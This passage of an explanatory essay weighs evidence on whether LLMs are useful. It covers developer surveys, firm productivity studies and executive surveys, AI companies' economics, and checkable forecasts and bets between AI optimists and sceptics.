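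The maintainers object largely because mistakes in submitted fixes take up their time. Suppose a maintainer could write a certain kind of fix in two hours and needs one hour to review somebody else's. If two-thirds of the submitted fixes are usable, the maintainer spends 1.5 hours reviewing for each usable one, so accepting contributions saves time. If only one in five is usable, that rises to five hours. The contributor may have spent only ten minutes on a prompt. AI makes fixes much quicker to submit but no quicker to review, so maintainers can be worse off even if the average AI-written fix is as good as the average human one used to be.

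Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux kernel, has written that a third or more of what even the best current tools produce is wrong or harmful, according to Optimized by Otto. Such tools may still be very good for a programmer who can quickly discard the bad output. In 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, fixed dozens of bugs that a researcher had found with AI tools and checked before reporting. But in January 2026 he ended curl's rewards for security reports after a flood of worthless ones, many of them AI-written.

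Many programmers who use the tools also dislike how companies promote them. *The Majority AI View* (Dash, 2025) argues that most technical people in the industry find LLMs useful but overhyped, and object to employers forcing the tools on everyone and ignoring valid criticism. Outsiders rarely hear this moderate view, according to Dash, a veteran technologist and writer. He says that virtually all the experts he talks to share it, and that many keep quiet because they fear for their careers. His contacts are not a random sample, and he wrote in October 2025, just before several prominent programmers became much more enthusiastic. But programmers who are now more impressed by the tools can still agree with him about the hype.

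Surveys from 2025 fit his account fairly well. In that year's survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and only 33% trusted it. DORA, a research programme at Google, found that about 90% of the technology workers it surveyed used AI at work, while 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated. Trust may well have risen since, because these surveys predate most of the improvement that Karpathy and Sanfilippo describe.

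Better accuracy would not remove every objection. *Concerns beyond the accuracy of AI output* (Storer, 2025) describes interviews for DORA with eight developers about their other worries. Five feared that their employer's private data might end up in a model's training data, and five feared that relying on AI would erode their own skills. Eight interviews are too few to show how common these worries are, but the worry about skills could grow as agents improve and programmers get less practice.

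A programmer can also reasonably use a tool daily without trusting it. Otto Kekäläinen, who wrote the post about the maintainers' bans, uses AI tools every day but tries to avoid them where he can't judge whether the result is correct.

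## Whether companies that use language models gain from them

Employers pay for many of the tools that programmers use, and a tool that programmers like may still earn the employer nothing. Estrada (2025) provided the most quoted evidence for this in August 2025, reporting in Fortune that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The number comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by NANDA, an AI agents project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

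### Where the 95% figure comes from

Estrada described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but the report's own account is more modest. NANDA interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected answers from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. None of these is a random sample, and an announcement rarely shows what a project later earned.

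The 5% that succeeded is a share of all the organisations NANDA asked, including those that never ran a pilot. About 60% had evaluated an AI tool made for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot of one, and 5% had gone on to use one successfully. The failure rate among organisations that ran a pilot was therefore 75%. About 40% of organisations reported deploying a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

A tool also counted as a success only if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A chatbot that saved each of a thousand employees ten minutes a day could easily fail this test, because nobody would notice the saving in the company's accounts. A tool would also fail if the company never tried to measure its effect. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations, it amounts to about three of them, so sampling error alone would allow a true figure anywhere from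 about 1% to 16%.

NANDA also found that employees at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, although only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. This suggests that the employees found the tools useful. The report is very weak evidence that the tools don't work, but it is reasonable evidence that in early 2025 few organisations could point to a large financial gain from a specialised AI tool. Later surveys with far better samples had similar results.

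### Customer support in one company, pay across Denmark

A company can measure output more easily when employees do the same task all day. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a firm that sells business software. The firm gave them an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare workers who had it with those who didn't have it yet. The assistant read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use or ignore.

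With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices gained the most. After two months on the job, they did as well as agents with more than six months of experience who didn't have the assistant. The most experienced agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Cui and colleagues similarly found that less experienced programmers gained more.

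The assistant ran on a model older than ChatGPT. It had learned from past conversations, including which ones ended well, so it could pass the best agents' habits on to new agents. It rarely had to handle anything very new, so its success is compatible with LeCun's doubts about generalisation.

Economists who study whole labour markets have found much smaller effects. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They chose eleven occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including software developers, teachers, accountants and journalists. They then compared the change in chatbot users' pay since ChatGPT's release with the change for similar people who didn't use chatbots.

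Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, and the gap had not grown since. By December 2024, the estimated effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than 2%. Even daily users and people who said they saved more than an hour a day had not gained any pay.

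One reason is that most users saved little time. An earlier version of the study, by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average saving at 3%, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. In OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), users at the company's business customers report saving more, 40 to 60 minutes a day, or roughly 8% to 12% of an eight-hour day. These users had newer tools, and their employers had chosen to pay for them, but the figures are users' own estimates, published by the seller.

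Employees' pay is an imperfect measure of what a firm gains. If an employee gets 3% more done but receives no raise, the employer keeps the benefit. The Danish study can't show whether this happened, because its data on firms' revenue ended in 2022. It also doesn't cover coding agents, which hardly anyone was using in 2024.

### How a halved task becomes a small saving

A support agent spends most of the day on the task that the assistant speeds up, but few jobs are like that. Suppose a software project takes 100 hours, of which 30 are coding. If AI halves the coding time, the project takes 85 hours, a saving of 15%. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, the saving would be 30%. In general, if a task makes up a share f of the work and AI saves a fraction s of the time it takes, the total saving is f × s.

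The 30% figure is realistic. The blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which writing and testing code made up 25% to 35% of software development. The rest includes working out what customers need, reviewing, fixing faults and meeting colleagues. Agents now help with some of these tasks too, which raises f, so the limit isn't fixed.

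AI can also add work. If people spend an extra 7 hours checking the code in the 100-hour project, the saving falls from 15% to 8%. The blog post cites data from the company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers in mid-2025. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more code changes, but reviews took 91% longer, and their organisations' measures of software delivery didn't improve. Faros did not assign AI to teams at random, so other differences between teams may explain part of these results, but they agree with Chen and Stratton's study of firms that adopted agents.

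The programmers' saving is also a smaller share of the whole firm's hours. If programmers make up a tenth of the staff and each saves 8% of their working time, the firm saves 0.8% of its hours, and it benefits only if it uses them. Eight per cent of one programmer's week is about three hours, which is too little to cut a job. Across 25 programmers, the saving equals two people's work. The firm can then employ fewer people, or build more software if a manager knows what else is worth building. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), Brian Elliott, who advises companies on work practices, says that AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it.

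Using AI can also save one employee time while making more work for others. An employee might use AI to write a report in one hour instead of two. If the report is longer than it needed to be and five colleagues each need an extra 15 minutes to read it, the company has lost 15 minutes overall, even though the employee truthfully reports saving an hour.

Humlum and Vestergaard found several signs of this kind of shift. Of the chatbot users in Denmark, 85% said they put the saved time into other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had entirely new tasks because of them. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks were checking the output or making sure its use was ethical and legal. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work, mostly because they had to watch for pupils who had used one.

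### What executives say about their own firms

Three recent surveys asked people inside companies about the results of using AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US executives, mostly chief financial officers, according to their summary for the Japanese research institute RIETI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports the annual survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI.

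| Survey | Period | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% of firms use AI; 89% saw no effect on productivity in three years; average gain 0.29% |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Around the end of 2025 | Average productivity gain of 1.8% in 2025, with 3.0% expected in 2026 |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Published August 2026 | 80% are more productive themselves; 37% see any effect on the company's operating profit |

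The gap between 0.29% over three years and 1.8% in one year is large, and US firms in the first survey were no more positive than the average. Some of the gap probably comes from the questions. Yotzov and colleagues offered five answers, from a large fall to a large rise, and counted "no impact" as zero. An executive whose firm had saved 0.8% of its hours would very likely have chosen "no impact", because sales per employee change by more than that in an ordinary year. The firms also differed. In Baslandze's survey, the median firm planned to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026 and the average was $8.3 million, so a few very large spenders pull up the average.

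Neither group of executives could see how their firms would have done without AI. METR's programmers had the same problem and badly misjudged AI's effect, although chief financial officers can at least check their firms' accounts. Baslandze and colleagues also link the gains more to innovation and demand than to extra equipment. They measure productivity by revenue, so a firm that used AI to make a product it could sell at a higher price would count as more productive even if its staff worked no faster.

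The executives themselves used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, so one would expect small gains. If AI doubled their speed during that time, they would save another 1.5 hours, or less than 4% of a normal week. US employees reported using it about as much.

Executives in the four-country survey expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, about five times what they had seen in the previous three. Their forecasts of their own firms' sales have been accurate, according to Yotzov and colleagues, but sales a year ahead are much easier to predict than the effect of a new technology. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of respondents in 2025 who expected AI to shrink their workforce was about double the share who reported in 2026 that it had, which is some reason to doubt executives' forecasts about AI.

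US Census Bureau figures are consistent with AI having a small effect on jobs so far. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 95.7% of businesses surveyed in the winter of 2025–26 said AI had not changed their number of employees in the past six months, while 2.3% said it had increased the number and 2.0% said it had reduced it. But only about 18% of businesses had used AI in the past two weeks, which is how the Census Bureau measures use, so most of the answers came from firms where AI could hardly have had an effect. Use has since spread, especially in larger firms. By October 2026, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees were using AI, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

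McKinsey's survey, the most recent of the three, is the hardest for optimists to explain. The share of large organisations putting agents into wide use rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of respondents who saw any effect on profit did not change. Only about 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of their operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. These high performers more often redesigned their work around AI than added it to existing routines. That may be why they did well, but well-run companies probably do many other things differently too.

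### What flat profits can show

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, draws a much stronger conclusion, writing that AI has "delivered zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech", according to Peck. His evidence is that profit margins and revenue per worker have been flat at the large US companies in the S&P 500 index, excluding the seven biggest technology firms.

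Flat margins rule out a large gain that companies have kept, but not a gain they have passed on to customers. Suppose a firm has $100 of revenue and $88 of costs, and AI cuts its costs by $1. Its profit rises from $12 to $13. If its competitors save the same amount and they all lower their prices to match, the firm's revenue falls to $99, its profit returns to $12, and its margin is almost what it was. Revenue per worker falls slightly, though each worker produces just as much. A gain of the size that Yotzov's executives report would also be far too small to see among the other things that affect profits.

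The opposite mistake is to treat any link between AI and productivity as an effect of AI. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, written for the business association Eurochambres, found that labour productivity is higher where more firms use AI, most clearly for process automation and image recognition, which often doesn't involve a language model. But Yotzov and colleagues found that firms which were already productive are more likely to adopt AI. In the Danish study, a 9% difference in pay looked like a benefit of chatbots until the researchers checked the years before ChatGPT. Colajanni's method removes fixed differences of this kind, but it can't remove the effect of a change that raises both AI use and productivity, such as new management that buys AI and makes other improvements.

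The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they explain productivity gains to investors, but these companies have a reason to want credit for using it.

### Delays and benefits that nobody counts

Federal Reserve staff conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far in official statistics. They attribute the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

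A small effect is unsurprising at this stage. The eleven occupations in the Danish study account for about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark. If everyone in them saved 3% of their time, the country would save 0.6% of its working hours, spread over two years, which is too small to distinguish from the normal variation in productivity.

Optimists reply that the gains will come later, once firms have reorganised. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity. At first, many owners replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic lists organisations' "natural resistance to change" as an obstacle to its growth.

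Economists call one version of this the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company with 100 employees takes five of them off their normal jobs for a year to redesign how it handles invoices. It pays for the same number of hours and produces about 5% less, so its measured productivity falls. The new process is an investment, but unlike a new machine it doesn't appear in the accounts. If it works, output rises in later years with no recorded cause. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 26% of new AI-related tasks consisted of fitting the tools into the workplace, as would be expected of firms near the bottom of the curve.

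This explanation can excuse any disappointing result, so it would be more convincing if firms that reorganised early pulled ahead of similar firms that didn't. The Danish evidence on this is mixed. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbots and trained people to use them, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day, but pay and hours had changed no more than elsewhere. Some firms also have reasons to wait that are unrelated to how well the models work. The consultant Rob Hornby told Peck that companies that might be liable for an agent's mistakes are stopping, for instance banks that worry about an agent buying something a customer didn't want.

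Other benefits may never appear in the statistics. National output excludes the value of a free chatbot answer to the person who asked, even if it saved them a visit to an accountant. It also excludes the benefit of less tedious work, which Humlum and Vestergaard suggest some employees may value in place of higher pay. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying a piece of software because they could build it with coding agents. A firm that builds for $5,000 what would have cost $50,000 saves $45,000, but the most visible effect in the statistics is a software company's lost sale.

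### Useful to customers, unprofitable for the seller

Even if every customer gained, the companies that make the models could lose money. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used its products each week. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, and AI data centres are the main reason the figure is so high. LeCun thinks the income won't cover the spending at today's prices. In June he warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI laboratories charge more (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). Marcus makes a similar case.

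Whether prices cover costs depends on which costs one counts. A hypothetical company with 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month would take in $2.4 billion a year. If answering their questions cost $15 per subscriber per month, or $1.8 billion a year, the company would have $600 million left. If it then spent $2 billion training its next model, it would lose $1.4 billion that year. Its supporters could accurately cite the $600 million surplus before training costs, and its critics the $1.4 billion loss.

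Suppose a typical subscriber saves three hours a month and values each hour at $30. The subscription is then worth $90 to someone who pays $20. The company would have to charge about $32 to break even, and the subscriber would still gain about $58. The company loses money because it keeps too little of this value, so its loss doesn't measure how useful the product is.

Raising prices is harder than this suggests. If half the subscribers left, the rest would have to pay for the same training, and the break-even price would rise from $32 to about $48. A company also can't charge much more than a rival with a nearly equal model. Competition can therefore eliminate profits even for companies that make a very capable technology, as it often has for airlines. Price may already matter to customers. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said running costs limited their use of AI, though most expected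 their organisations to invest more.

LeCun's warning is about investors, and he could be right about them even if he is wrong about what the models can do. Many people who bought British railway shares in the 1840s lost their money, but passengers still used the railways. A crash would hurt model development, because training depends on investors' money, but existing models would remain usable as long as somebody paid to run them. LeCun also has a stake in how investors see LLMs, since his own company competes for their money.

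### What people's willingness to pay shows

If people are still paying for a tool with their own money after months of use, that is good evidence that it is useful to them. They have seen it fail as well as succeed and still think it is worth the price. This evidence has an advantage over METR's surveys of how much faster people feel, because people can exaggerate in a survey without spending any money.

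Spending on AI is weaker evidence that a company gains from it when the buyer isn't the user. According to Peck, one participant at a dinner for personnel executives described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the money had bought. Company boards are pressing chief executives to show results from AI, and some executives have lost their jobs for moving too slowly, so a manager may find it safer to buy the tools than to explain not buying them. A renewal would be stronger evidence if it came from a department that pays from its own budget and could have spent the money on staff. Most of those 1.2 billion weekly users probably pay nothing, so their use shows only that they find a chatbot worth their time.

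Payment also reveals little about whether a model can solve new problems. The customer-support assistant was worth paying for because it repeated what the best agents already did. Companies also pay for spreadsheets and search engines, which nobody considers generally intelligent. A low price doesn't show that a machine lacks ability, either. A pocket calculator costs a few dollars because anyone can make one, though no person can match it at arithmetic. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that several independent programs have checked. That proof is far stronger evidence of what an LLM can do than any subscription, even though Anthropic could sell it to hardly anyone.

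## Predictions and bets that can be checked

Customer spending shows what the models are worth to customers now, but LeCun and the company leaders he disagrees with argue mostly about the future. Some people on both sides have made forecasts specific enough to check. One of the clearest is a small bet azsantosk made with Michael Vassar in May 2023 that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* (azsantosk, 2023) describes the bet, which had a deadline, terms close to those of a public forecasting question, and an agreed judge for disputes, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In July 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-level score, which Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* mentions, so azsantosk seems to have won.

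The bet was informative because Vassar expected the opposite. Suppose an optimist gives an event an 80% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%. The result favours the optimist's view by 8 to 1 if the event happens, and the sceptic's by 4.5 to 1 (90% against 20%) if it doesn't. If both had said 95%, we would learn nothing from the result about which of them understands AI better.

Famous forecasts are a poor sample, because people like to repeat their opponents' mistakes. Taylor has a broader sample, collecting specific, near-term forecasts and scoring them each year. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged twelve forecasts about 2025 and found one correct, one partly correct, and ten false or probably false. Nine of those ten had expected too much of AI. Taylor points out that people who make striking short-term forecasts are more likely to be optimists.

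Taylor also made sixteen forecasts for 2026. The table lists the eight that are easiest to score from public evidence about AI's abilities or the AI business.

| Forecast for 2026, made in 2025 | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Julian Schrittwieser: models can work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 | Met, by METR's measure of task length at 50% success |
| Eric Schmidt: world-class AI mathematicians within a year | Roughly met, perhaps some months late |
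| Mustafa Suleyman: AI can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | Missed; the best models manage about a working week |
| Emad Mostaque: AI is probably better, faster and cheaper at any job done on a screen | Missed |
| David Patterson: AI can do all jobs | Missed, barring a very eventful few weeks |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human at anything, by 2026 at the latest | Same |
| François Chollet: the AI bubble bursts, perhaps in 2026 | Had not happened by November |
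| Gary Marcus: home robots will be "all demo and very little product" | Looks right, though "very little" has no threshold |

The optimists forecast well when they named one ability and badly when they predicted a machine that could do everything. Eight forecasts are too few for a firm conclusion, but this pattern fits the uneven results from ARC-AGI-3 and METR's messier tasks.

### What the sceptics predicted

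LeCun's best-known failed prediction dates from 2022. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but LeCun believed that no text explained this, so a machine trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never gonna learn about this". Chatbots have answered the question correctly since 2023. A model might now have memorised the answer from the interview, but anyone can check by asking about different objects.

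He deserves some credit for choosing an example that anyone could test. But because he said "never", one good answer could refute the prediction, and no amount of waiting could confirm it. The failed prediction also counts against only part of his theory, since a model that can describe what happens to the object may still be unable to control a robot that pushes the table.

In Seoul in October 2025, LeCun said that existing LLMs "will become obsolete within five years", according to Asia Business Daily's *Professor Yann LeCun*. Financial News' *Current AI Understands the Physical World Less Than a Cat* (2025) adds that he expected designs based on JEPA, his alternative to LLMs, to become mainstream in the same period. Both forecasts are open until October 2030. After a year there is little sign of either, as LLMs still lead on nearly every test of general ability.

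The prediction will be hard to judge in 2030 because "obsolete" has no agreed meaning. If a robot plans with a JEPA and uses an LLM to talk to its owner, both sides could claim to have been right. A checkable version might be that none of the ten most-used AI assistants in October 2030 will rely mainly on next-token prediction.

Marcus has warned since 2022 that deep learning is hitting a wall, and whether he was right depends on what he expected to stop improving. GPT-4.5's poor score on the ARC grid puzzles suggests that pretraining alone was giving smaller returns by early 2025. But if his claim covers LLMs with reinforcement learning and tools, it was badly wrong. Their best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months, and they proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

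In January 2020 Marcus gave GPT-2 simple problems, such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another, which GPT-2 answered with five. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes a cycle in which larger models pass such tests and sceptics look for slightly harder ones. Before GPT-4 came out, Marcus offered to bet that he and a colleague would find many failures in its reasoning within a day. He would very likely have won. But a model that is right 99% of the time still fails ten questions in a thousand, so we learn much less from a bet on whether failures exist than from a bet on how often they occur.

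At the end of 2025, Marcus also scored his own predictions, counting sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence ones for that year as correct. One was a precise, contested prediction that by the end of the year no system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. Taylor agreed that Marcus got this right. Others, such as his claim that the economics of AI look dubious, are matters of opinion.

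Gary Marcus's forecasts about money and neurosymbolic AI are also hard to check. He predicted that 2025 would be remembered as the peak of the bubble but added that valuations might rise before they fell, so the claim will be hard to refute for years. He also predicted "slim" profit margins for LLMs in 2029. Traders in a small Manifold market, *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, gave this a 42% chance, but it is unclear whether the margin includes the cost of training. He expected work on neurosymbolic AI to escalate in 2026, which has already happened if Claude Code counts as neurosymbolic, as he believes. People who consider it an LLM product won't be persuaded.

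### What the optimists predicted

Amodei said in March 2025 that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. When the six months ran out, Taylor scored the prediction as false in the relevant sense. Anthropic later reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Amodei was about a year early if he meant his own company's code, and further off if he meant everybody's.

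Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents may join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Many programmers had started handing work to agents by the end of 2025. The second half of the forecast failed for most companies, since 89% of the executives in Yotzov's survey saw no effect of AI on productivity over three years. Altman could still say he was not wrong, because he wrote only that these things "may" happen.

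In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both dates have passed and hospitals still train radiologists. Hinton has since said that he was thinking only of reading scans. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, so even a program that read every scan perfectly would do only part of their job.

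In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, as *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) records. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against each forecast, and an investor offered to raise the first bet to $10 million, according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk didn't respond. Wadhwa and Marcus had already offered to bet against an earlier forecast of his in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022). His silence doesn't make a forecast wrong, and $1 million means little to him, but without an agreed bet nobody has to settle what "smarter" means.

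A forecast that misses its deadline may be off by only a few months. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems with a $1 million prize each, in 2025. A common way to score a probability is to square its difference from the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. McLau's forecast scores 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss, while a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, which is nearly perfect. Yet OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. McLau was wrong by nine months, but the score doesn't measure how late the event came, so it favors the person who said 1% even if that person expected to wait fifty years.

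Forecasts for several dates reduce this problem. One forecast from Epoch AI gives AI a 10% chance of copying an interactive economic model on the first attempt by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. The forecaster's standard is strict, since he counts only a result he would use in his own work, but he is the only judge.

Optimists can also be too cautious. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. METR's latest estimate puts the horizon at about one week and its doubling time at 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach two weeks in early 2027. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) went further and called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. That prediction is still open, though according to METR's November assessment the most important parts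 of training still depend on people.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had just left OpenAI after six years, made the most detailed bet between the two sides on 30 December 2024. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore needed to be at least 91% confident of winning for the bet to make sense financially. In January 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning.

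Judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet, and they can take months to do so. They must determine whether AI could do each task at modest cost, even if no company has tried. The suggested limit is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to a task, but ten separate specialised systems wouldn't count. The bet excludes robots, partly because progress in hardware is so unpredictable.

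| Task | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and describe it without inventing anything | Untested on these terms |
| 2. Answer questions about new novels, including what the text only implies | Perhaps met by the end of 2025, in Taylor's view |
| 3. Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Unproven |
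| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Close |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Untested on these terms |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unproven |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books almost alone | No accepted example |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost alone | No accepted example |
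| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries almost alone | Arguable |
| 10. Turn proofs from the literature into a form that a machine can check | Probably possible; needs a formal test |

On 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This was one party's estimate, since no ruling is due until after the deadline, and zero now looks too low.

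Task 10 is the strongest candidate. That same month, Anthropic produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people first proved in the 1990s. But the bet also requires breadth. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the original wording, Marcus and Brundage changed the test so that the AI has to convert 20 papers from different areas, all resting on results already in formal libraries. A system with a 95% chance on each paper would convert all 20 only 36% of the time.

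GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence on task 4, but those games are turn-based, and "almost any new video game" presumably includes fast three-dimensional ones.

One could argue that OpenAI's October results complete task 9, because most of them needed little human help. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and whether anything in those papers shifted a paradigm. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a weaker candidate, because Alpöge guided it for months.

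Task 6 is stricter than it sounds. If bugs occur independently, a 10,000-line program has at least a 90% chance of containing none only if the programmer averages fewer than one bug per 95,000 lines. Few human programmers could meet that standard, although Marcus and Brundage describe the task as one for human experts.

Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the tasks, so it must produce a book, a screenplay or a discovery that the judges accept. One reader who commented under the bet thought that these three tasks would take something close to superintelligence and that the terms favored Marcus. But both men agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, so Marcus would find it hard to dismiss such a result.

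### Bettors who changed their minds

Bets can also show how people react when the evidence goes against them. The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a midterm exam in labour economics, and it got a D. Caplan reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, and bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that no AI would get A's on five of six of his exams by January 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm, with the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan writes that he suspected his blog post had leaked into the training data, but friends told him there was no new data. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded the exam separately and gave it the same mark, though he wasn't yet sure he had won.

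Barnett had taken the other side in an earlier bet, which he and Tamay Besiroglu came to expect to lose. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they offered even odds that at most one of several milestones would occur by the start of 2026. The milestones included scores above 80% on every subject of a broad knowledge test and above 90% on a mathematics test.

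In March 2025 Besiroglu bet Litt that by March 2030 AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without mathematical guidance and for at most $100,000 of computing each. Besiroglu's *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025) gives the terms. Litt offered 3 to 1 odds, which makes sense only if he thought Besiroglu's chance of winning was below 25%.

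Litt also judges the bet, which would normally be a weakness, but he has made concessions against his own interest. In February 2026, eight months before OpenAI released its 372 results, he wrote "I now expect to lose this bet", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). Leech and colleagues put the average cost per result at no more than about $1,000. If Litt decides that one of the number theory papers is good enough and that the model wrote it without help, AI will have met his standard more than three years early.

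## How to weigh users' reports against failed tests

Litt could see that he was losing his bet because he and Besiroglu had written down what would decide it. Most people who argue about LLMs have not agreed on such terms. A programmer describes doing a week's work in a day, and a researcher describes a puzzle that the same model failed. Each suspects the other of having been fooled, but both accounts may be accurate.

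### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied nuclear missiles for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), found that officials who used the figures for a missile's accuracy had fewer doubts about them than the engineers who produced them. The engineers knew the figures' weak points. For example, American missiles had been tested over the Pacific but would have crossed the Arctic in a war, so somebody had to argue that one kind of flight predicted the other. Outsiders, including people who preferred bombers to missiles, had the most doubts.

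MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough. In this pattern, doubt is fairly high among the people who produce the knowledge, falls among those at a middle distance from them, and rises again among those further away. He presented it in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) as a rough scheme that several pieces of research suggested.

Parts of the dispute over LLMs fit MacKenzie's scheme. In a company that uses coding agents, programmers see the wrong answers, while managers mostly see finished work and usage figures. Dash's contacts, who found the tools useful but resented employers who forced them on everyone, are about as doubtful as the scheme predicts. LeCun belongs with the outsiders at the far end, even though he is an expert, because MacKenzie includes people committed to a rival technology in that group.

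The pattern doesn't fit the people closest to the technology well. Altman and Amodei are managers, so their confidence is no surprise, but many of the people who build the models are just as confident. Greg Brockman, an engineer who co-founded OpenAI, made such strong claims about GPT-6 Astra that Marcus challenged him over whether it was human-level AI.

Some of this confidence may be justified, because laboratory staff work with models months before anyone else does. Some of it is probably a selection effect, because a researcher who thinks LLMs are a dead end has little reason to join a company that builds them. The staff are also answering a different question from the missile engineers, since someone can distrust a current model's output and still expect next year's model to be far better.

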